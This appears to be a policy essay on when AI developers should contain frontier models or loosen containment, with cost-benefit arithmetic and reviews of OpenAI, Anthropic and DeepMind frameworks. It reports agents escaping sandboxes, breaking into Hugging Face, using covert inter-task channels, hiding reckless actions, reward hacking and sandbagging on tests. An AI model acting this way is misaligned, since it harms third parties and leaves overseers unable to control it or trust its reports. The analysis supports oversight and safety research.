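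"Too early" is a much better objection to applying heavy containment than to developing it. Engineers who develop a container years before anyone needs it waste some of their own time, but when a developer puts a harmless model into a heavy container, everyone who works with the model loses time, possibly for months.

### Was 2017 too early to start?

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues gave several reasons for engineers to start work on containers before AGI exists. They pointed out that technology forecasts are unreliable. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Secure systems also take a long time to develop, because independent experts have to review them and engineers have to fix the problems they find. Some improvements require deep changes to widely used software, so researchers have to identify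 them early enough to influence its next generation. Developers also might not get another chance to contain a dangerous system if it escaped.

*The AGI Containment Problem* had given another, more practical reason a year earlier. Laboratories would need time to adapt containers to their own equipment and working habits, and would do this better without pressure to get everything right the first time.

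The forecasting examples are selective. Experts have also expected technologies far too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But the argument requires only that the date is uncertain and that little is lost by being ready too soon, not that forecasts err in one particular direction.

Events have supported the point about lead time. Babcock and colleagues reported that most predictions put human-level AGI 15 to 25 years away, which meant 2032 at the earliest. By 2026, agents were already getting past their containers, whether or not they counted as AGI. OpenAI had to make in weeks the kind of changes that the guidelines recommended engineers make over years. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company removed potentially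 vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent access rights, and redesigned its network controls so that a single breach would not by itself open a route to the internet.

These repairs apply least privilege, an old security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended building on this principle in 2016. OpenAI could have made most of these changes without knowing anything about the model that later broke out.

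The warning about second chances hasn't come true so far. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, withdrew researchers' access to it, and then resumed work on the others. OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the weights. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, OpenAI might not have had another chance.

Some of the early design work also aged badly. Babcock and colleagues steered engineers towards technical tripwires and planned for a system that only a few carefully chosen people would interact with. Since then, monitors that read a model's reasoning have become one of OpenAI's main protections, and the company's researchers now work with agents throughout the day. A laboratory that had finished its container that year and stopped there would have prepared for the wrong kind of system. Early work lasts best when it doesn't depend on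 how the AI works, as with isolation, permissions and logs.

### What OpenAI's slowdown cost

OpenAI has published some figures on what is lost under tight restrictions, which previously could only be guessed. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran sandboxed code during training. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

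OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company says the new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a total. Fortune reports that outside experts estimate the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million.

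Much of this loss came from containing late, although an opponent of early containment could cite all of it. OpenAI had to interrupt work already under way, move it to new systems and investigate an intrusion at the same time. A developer that built the same protections before starting would have avoided much of the disruption.

The lasting cost is easier to see in OpenAI's estimate for monitoring, which uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If the total amount of computing is fixed, the share left for the models' own work is:

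1/1.2 ≈ 83%

A laboratory would therefore lose about a sixth of that work. This is a serious expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but far less than people expect from heavy containment. The figure covers only monitoring, though, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work.

The restrictions also delayed safety research, which can happen even when a developer contains a model in order to study it. In mid-August, a significant number of projects involving Astra, then an unreleased model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, but that work also had to wait.

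### Where the computing went

When a laboratory restricts one model, it can shift computing to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company confined Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

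These figures are enough to work out how large the restricted part was. If A is the computing that Astra-class models had before the restriction and O is what the other models had, then:

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, which gives O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra had about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this matches colleagues' accounts of researchers finding other uses for computing that could no longer go to Astra.

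This weakens the claim that containing the most dangerous model halts research. But the amount of computing in use is a poor measure of progress, and researchers can't answer some questions by studying another model. For example, running a weaker model reveals little about how Astra behaves on long tasks.

Researchers will tend to move their work to the least restricted models, which may be nearly as capable as the restricted ones. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part in the Hugging Face intrusion alongside the internal model. A developer that tightens the rules for its newest model should therefore also check what its second newest model can do.

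### Rules that people stop respecting

If a container is too strict, researchers may disable part of it because it is inconvenient, as Babcock and colleagues warned. The risk is greatest when the model seems harmless, because staff see no reason for the inconvenience. Staff who get used to working around the rules for a weak model may also keep doing so when a dangerous one arrives. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to put every model in the same strict container.

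Public warnings can lose their force in a similar way. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November. thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what it had.

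If a developer holds back every model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, about nine in ten of those models will turn out to be safe, even if the policy is right. The public will remember those false alarms and may take the next warning less seriously. A developer can protect its credibility by explaining what it has found. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because of a general worry about the effects of easily generated text, whereas Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown security flaws in essentially all major software.

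### Defenders and rivals

Restrictions can also keep people from getting help they need from a model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, reports that an American model's safety limits got in the way of Hugging Face's defence against the July intrusion, and it turned to a Chinese open model. The attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the limits hindered the victim more than the attacker. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software.

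Strictly speaking, this loss came from limits on what a released product would do, not from containment. Better containment of OpenAI's test would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the same kind of loss occurs whenever a developer seals off a model that could have found flaws for defenders to fix. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access, which has fewer drawbacks than opening the model to everyone.

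Developers worry most about losing ground to rivals. Babcock and colleagues expected that anyone who used heavy containment in a race would fall behind. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Part of its reasoning, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), was that pausing alone while other developers carried on with weaker protections could leave the world less safe.

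The argument has some force if the careful developer would do better with the lead than its rivals, but every developer is inclined to believe this about itself. It also applies much more to stopping altogether than to working inside a container. A two-week pause is short when companies release new models every few months, and a leading company could survive having a sixth less computing for some of its work. The argument is strongest against heavy containment that lasts a year or more, which no major developer has tried.

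### Dangerous before release

Many safety rules treat public release as the moment a model becomes dangerous. A check at release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The trouble started during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI dates the agents' first message to one another to 12 May 2026.

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests before release do nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it. It compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong precautions long before anyone uses their work.

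*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. It says Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If Anthropic had waited for the announcement to apply its strictest controls, the model would have been available internally without them for all of that time.

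Models can also be used very widely inside a laboratory. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people. Containing a model in August would have been much harder than in the spring, because it would have interrupted a large part of the laboratory's work and so put managers under pressure to grant exceptions.

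Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a developer contains a model too late. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that when customers use a model, its problems become public and the company often fixes them, but internal use gives outsiders nothing to react to. Most legal duties also begin at release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that a few insiders could misuse powerful internal models or use them to gather power without anyone outside knowing. A container designed only to restrain the model would not prevent that, because the insiders would be in charge of it.

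METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without permission, but not ones that would have survived a serious attempt to remove them. METR expected such groups to become substantially harder to remove over the following months.

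### When the model has helped to build its container

A container built late may have to hold a system that has already learned a good deal about it. Developers publish reports on their failures, as they should, and models learn from text on the internet. A model trained next year could learn how this year's containers failed and what developers changed in response.

The model may even have written some of the code that contains it. OpenAI reports that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of work its researchers gave to coding agents in January 2026, and that the amount has grown since. Much of that code may have nothing to do with security, but a company that works this way would have to make a deliberate effort to keep its models from working on the code that restrains them. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other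 models.

A container written by a model could be weak even if no model plans to escape. The code may contain ordinary mistakes, and a similar model might be unusually good at finding them because it tends to make the same ones. If a model did have bad intentions, a container it had helped write would protect poorly against it. Engineers who build the critical parts early can at least review them before relying on the system those parts are supposed to hold. This advantage is shrinking because even early work now starts with the help of existing models.

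### Which mistake is worse?

| | Heavy containment too early | Containment too late |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lost time, computing and benefits; more if a careless rival takes the lead | Anything from no harm to a catastrophe, depending on what the model can do |
| Reversibility | The developer can loosen the rules at any time, but cannot recover the delay | Nobody can recall weights that have spread or data that others have copied |
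| Visibility | Staff notice the delays every day; nobody sees the discoveries they would have made | Often no sign until someone finds the damage, possibly at another company |

The table supports caution for a model that might be very dangerous, because only containing it too late can cause irreparable loss. This applies much less to a weak model. If OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 in February 2019, the harm would probably have been slight, and strict containment would have burdened its researchers a good deal for no benefit. Containing too late does more harm as models become more capable. Needless delay also loses more, since a more capable model could do more good, but people can usually make up that loss later.

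The losses from containing a model too early can't always be recovered. If a sealed model could have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did, the patients who suffered in the meantime would not get that time back. If a careful company really did lose the lead to a reckless one, loosening its rules afterwards might not regain it. These are the best reasons to deny that containing too early is the less harmful mistake, and both depend on the delay being long.

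The delays caused by containment are easier to see than the accidents it prevents, which pushes developers to contain too late, even though an accident could do far more harm than the delays. An engineer who waits two days for permission to run a test knows exactly how much time the rule took, but nobody knows which rule prevented an accident. After a year without accidents, a company will therefore have many complaints about its container and no proof that it needs one. With drug regulation, the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see, because its victims can come forward, while people who would have benefited from a drug stuck in review may never know. A regulator may therefore be too slow for the same sort of reason that an AI developer is too hasty.

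After an accident, a developer can contain too much. In late July OpenAI did not know which of its research projects were safe, so it stopped a great many and cleared them one at a time. Some of those projects were presumably harmless, and their researchers were held up because the company had contained other work too late. Containing that work earlier would have prevented the break-in and much of the overreaction.

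### How much can exposure teach?

Those who favour gradual exposure think that isolating a system prevents developers from learning what they most need to know. OpenAI took a version of this view in its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it described AGI as arriving through a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the use of the current one, small failures are regrettable but instructive, and society has time to adapt.

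The post set off an argument about GPT-2, which OpenAI now described as a case of disproportionate caution. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history". He said that releasing GPT-2 in stages had itself been a form of gradual exposure. He objected that OpenAI's new account inclines it to release models unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Nobody is likely to have such evidence about a new model, so a developer that demanded it would nearly always contain models too late.

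The best evidence for exposure comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks carried out over a network, which were hard to reproduce in a test.

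A longer review might have found more, but probably not everything. Real work lasts for days, involves other people's software and goes wrong in ways that test designers don't think of. Models are also increasingly likely to suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic learned something from use that it had not learned from testing. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so the company seems to have had time to improve the model before announcing it, but it still could not say that reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared.

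The same history can support the other side. According to an extract posted under the title *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic was impressed by the model's reliability in testing and early use, and began using it quite broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions the model then took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Early results had made the company confident enough to loosen its supervision while it was still learning how the model behaved.

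A developer learns from exposure only if someone notices the failures and they are small enough to survive. Developers have a poor record of noticing them. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May but did not understand them, and Anthropic overlooked its earliest incident for about seven months. In Anthropic's favour, its staff were monitoring the use of Mythos Preview when the worrying behaviour came up. That looks more like a light form of containment than an alternative to it, because the model does real work while people watch it and limit what it can reach.

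Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concludes from the break-in that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that defenders everywhere need wide access to AI. Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders did detect the July intrusion before OpenAI understood it. Developers could adopt part of the proposal by letting outside researchers study an untested model inside a container, without exposing anyone to it.

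People who agree on gradual exposure must still decide how quickly to take each step. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or under compulsion, rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios adds that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. By Toner's measure, the pause's two-week length matters less than OpenAI's decision to keep its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of how its models behaved.

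## How can a developer decide when to contain, and when to loosen?

Delaying a training run until there is more evidence helps only if somebody has decided what evidence would be enough. Developers can contain every new model until they have shown it is safe, contain a model once it reaches a certain level of ability, or contain it after something has gone wrong. The large companies now use a mixture of these rules.

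### By default, at a threshold or after a warning

If containment is the default, the developer has to justify loosening it. One way is to write a safety case, as companies in aviation and nuclear power already do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. The setting matters because a good argument for letting a model run code on an isolated machine does not justify giving it access to email.

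OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on any of the most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as something to work towards, since a model's behaviour changes with each new level of ability and is harder to analyse than an aircraft's. Containing by default protects against dangers nobody has thought to test for. But it puts the same burden on a harmless model as on a dangerous one, and a determined sceptic can always ask for more evidence.

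A capability threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards must apply. Researchers can work freely with models below it, so the safeguards restrict work only on the models most likely to need them. This works if the developer notices when a model crosses the threshold and already knows what to do next.

A developer that waits for a warning sign before tightening containment gives up nothing until one appears. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits. Waiting worked in this case because the sign was harmless,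 someone was looking for it and the company could undo the damage. OpenAI's agents also showed early signs in May, but the company did not act on them in time.

### Where the thresholds came from

AI companies began publishing capability thresholds in late 2023, mostly without explaining how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Karnofsky tried to supply the reasoning. The paper concerns "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying its work if they aren't ready. Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean this level of ability, not an alarm inside a container.

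On this account, a good tripwire is tied to a plausible way of causing harm, might be crossed fairly soon, and requires protections difficult enough to need advance planning. Karnofsky also looked for abilities with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or at least a real chance of causing more than $100 billion. The six candidates include helping an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating AI research.

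Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If a model fails a much easier test, the developer can be fairly sure it would fail the limit eval too. If it passes the limit eval, it might still be harmless in practice, but no feasible test remains that could show this, so the developer should assume it may be dangerous.

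OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an established hacking benchmark, so the benchmark could no longer measure the model's limits. OpenAI then built a test from more recent flaws and had experts try the model against well-protected software. Astra found previously unknown flaws and showed that it could exploit them.

Karnofsky offered the list as a starting point, without extensive evidence for each item. *METR's Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how far companies adopted the general approach. The common elements include plans to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready, and timetables for testing models during training as well as before release.

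### What company policies require before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat. The framework's three areas do not include persuasion, which Karnofsky included and which could help a model get past its gatekeepers.

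At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model during development. If the ability concerns cybersecurity, the company must also have safeguards against misalignment before using the model internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, safeguards must apply during development whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. The company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

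The policy had two gaps that later mattered. The July 2026 break-in began in training and evaluations, which are arguably not large-scale internal use, so the misalignment requirement did not clearly cover them. The company had also not yet specified its response to Critical abilities, as the April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, by which time its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

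Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025, the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety-case reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research. The change covers the ability most likely to make a model dangerous inside the company that built it, but a model that is good only at hacking could still be used internally without triggering this review.

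Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, withdrew the company's promise to pause training. Anthropic now relies more on publishing its risk assessments. Its August 2026 risk report, for instance, covers how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A published assessment lets outsiders criticise a decision, but it doesn't commit the company to stopping at any particular point.

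### When does containment pay?

Karnofsky writes that a safeguard should, in principle, reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, including any delay to AI's benefits.

Suppose that containing a model costs $30 million, counting the delay. If the model has a dangerous ability, using it without containment will cause a loss of $5 billion, including losses to people outside the company. Containment prevents 80% of that loss, or $4 billion. If p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, containment pays when:

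p × $4 billion > $30 million, which gives p > 0.75%

Suppose the developer first estimates the probability at 5%. Containment then prevents an average loss of $200 million, so it is worth spending $30 million on.

The developer now runs a test that misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The table shows what a clean result means for this test and for a better one that misses only 10% of dangerous models.

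| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Average loss containment would still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30% | 15 | 855 | 1.7% | $69 million |
| Misses 10% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | $23 million |

The developer can loosen containment after a clean result on the better test, but not after one on the weaker test, because the expected loss from loosening would then be $69 million, more than the $30 million cost of containment. With these figures, a clean result justifies loosening only if the test misses less than about 13% of dangerous models.

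A bad result is also less conclusive than it looks. The weaker test flags 130 of the 1,000 models, and 95 of the 130 are safe. But a flagged model still has a 27% chance of being dangerous, so containing it is easily worthwhile.

The break-even point depends on what each protection costs. If disconnecting a test from the internet cost $1 million and prevented half of the loss, it would be worth the money whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.04%. So it makes sense to apply cheap protections to every new model by default and save expensive ones for models that reach a threshold.

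The calculation so far also leaves out the option of not running the model. At the starting probability of 5%, containment still leaves an average loss of $50 million, because it prevents only four fifths of the damage. Containment itself costs $30 million, so the research would have to be worth at least $80 million to justify running the model.

### Why the sum can mislead

Some losses are irreversible and much larger than $5 billion. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss in the example were $500 billion and everything else stayed the same, containment would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.0075%. A test would justify loosening containment only if it missed no more than about 1 dangerous model in 800.

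A developer could hardly prove that a test was that good. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models, the developer would have to try it on 29 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 800 would take about 2,400 such models, again with none missed. Developers can create some dangerous models on purpose, as Anthropic did by training one on tasks that allowed cheating, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous unexpectedly.

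Waiting is also more valuable when harm is irreversible. In the original example, loosening after a clean result on the better test saves only about $7 million on average. If the developer expects a much better test next month, it may be wise to wait for that test before loosening the rules, because the developer can loosen them later but can't recall copied weights.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, distorts the calculation more than ordinary test errors do. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Suppose some dangerous models always hide their abilities successfully, and the better test catches 90% of the others. If more than about 3% of dangerous models can hide, the test misses too many for a clean result to justify loosening containment. OpenAI says that when it suspects sandbagging, it will either find a way to draw out the model's real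 ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. Assuming an upper limit is safer, but less useful if the developer has to assume the worst about every model.

The starting probability is uncertain too, and no one can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance for a new kind of AI. If the developer had started at 7% instead of 5%, a clean result on the better test would leave a 0.8% chance of danger, and containment would still be worthwhile. The calculation therefore can't settle a close decision, and is more useful for showing that a decision isn't close or that a better test would change it. When the possible harm is irreversible, a developer can use the highest probability that an informed colleague would seriously defend. Even then, the developer should say in advance what evidence would lower that number, or it could end up containing a harmless model forever.

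A real test can be wrong in ways that a developer discovers only later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities.

### Mythos Preview, withheld but in use

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because of the damage it could do. The company already knew that the model could find serious software flaws, so testing that ability again would not have made release safer. Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders secure critical systems and safeguards improve, though it accepts that some risk will remain. Both changes would reduce the damage that models with this ability could do.

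This is a sensible basis for loosening, but Anthropic has not said how many systems defenders must secure or how good the safeguards must be. By August 2026 it was giving some partners access to the later Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking, while the models it released generally came with filters that block prohibited hacking. Loosening restrictions for some users before others limits the damage if the decision to loosen is wrong.

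Internal use raised the separate question of what the model would do by itself. Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review before wider use missed the most worrying behaviour. A clean result after one day might have justified a small, closely supervised trial, but it was weak evidence for using the model as broadly as Anthropic did.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to another model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI had trained the model to work on difficult problems for a long time, which also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

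Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. This is reasonable evidence that the company had dealt with the failures it knew about, but a replay cannot test whether the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi welcomes the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for a model known to get around restrictions whenever it can, because such models will get better at it. This is a strong argument against loosening further based on the monitor's record alone, but a weaker one against limited access now, while the monitor can still recognise what the model is doing.

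OpenAI handled uncertainty about Astra more cautiously. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It applied stricter controls without waiting for proof and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet them. Waiting to confirm the rating would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

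Whether this satisfied OpenAI's own policy is debatable. The policy called for a halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards. Arguably, OpenAI specified them in August and stopped all the work that fell short. But it was writing the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release, and agreeing on protections in advance is supposed to avoid that pressure.

The new monitoring rules also depend on how capable the model is. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. Using a known model as the threshold is convenient because staff don't have to prove that a new model is dangerous before monitoring it. However, OpenAI set the threshold at a level where it had already seen trouble, since agents running Sol had taken part in the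 July intrusion. A model that was weaker overall but unusually good at hacking might also fall below the threshold.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical ability (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

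### Did the evidence justify it?

OpenAI's evidence for Astra included a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the original evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of a released product, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal of an action.

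This is a large improvement, but *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, even a perfect record would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also designed the test after the incident, while it was training models to avoid the same kinds of behaviour. A good result is therefore stronger evidence against a repeat of the July incident than against a different failure.

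Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to consider people who might misuse it. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About 1 request in 12 still got through, so the case for release depended on filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. OpenAI concluded that these layers reduced the risk enough to release Astra. The published figures are evidence that Astra was better protected than Sol, but they don't establish how much protection a Critical model needs.

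On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was in the most severe category, OpenAI's 30-minute rule required staff to pause the run roughly two hours earlier.

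OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the one involved. Whether or not this was the run it restarted in August, the incident casts doubt on the evidence for restarting. OpenAI had accepted that its network controls and monitoring were ready, but within weeks an agent got out of a sandbox and an automatic stop failed, although the monitor worked quickly.

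OpenAI's next round of evidence was better suited to the decision because it tested the container directly. Astra's good behaviour in August had mainly shown that one model was less inclined to attack. For *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, OpenAI built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. However, a more capable model may later find flaws that these models missed.

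*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was training its models offline by default, and that a run was supposed to stop automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, or if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds would not include the time staff spend deciding, so the automatic stop during training is the more important change for an incident like September's.

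### What should a developer see before it loosens?

Anthropic's restarts in August suggest more specific conditions. It resumed its internal hacking evaluations after it had added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, searched recent transcripts for earlier escapes, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, then allowed most to resume under a similar monitor. Some stayed on hold until a person could review them, and others until the company had an improved monitor. Deciding task by task let harmless work continue without using its good record to justify resuming the rest.

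Anthropic had also set strict exit criteria in the spring for teams it had moved to security work, so they knew what they had to finish before returning to their usual projects. This made it harder for people to declare the work finished just because they were tired of it. But criteria cover only what somebody thought to include, and these had missed evaluations run by outside companies.

A developer could require at least these kinds of evidence before it loosens a restriction:

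- **The container has survived an attack.** Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It recommends doing this inside a second sandbox and at length before the real tests begin.
- **The tests can catch a dangerous model.** The developer has tried them on models with known faults and can estimate how many they miss.
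- **The stop works.** Staff have triggered it during a realistic run and measured the whole delay, from the first sign of trouble to the last action.
- **The evidence matches the new access.** Good behaviour in an offline test may justify longer offline tests, but not an open connection to the internet.

The developer should then remove one restriction at a time, starting with those it could restore quickly. It might allow longer runs before giving a model more tools, and supervised internal use before use by customers. It should release the weights last, if at all. Removing restrictions one at a time will give staff a better idea of which one to put back if the model misbehaves.
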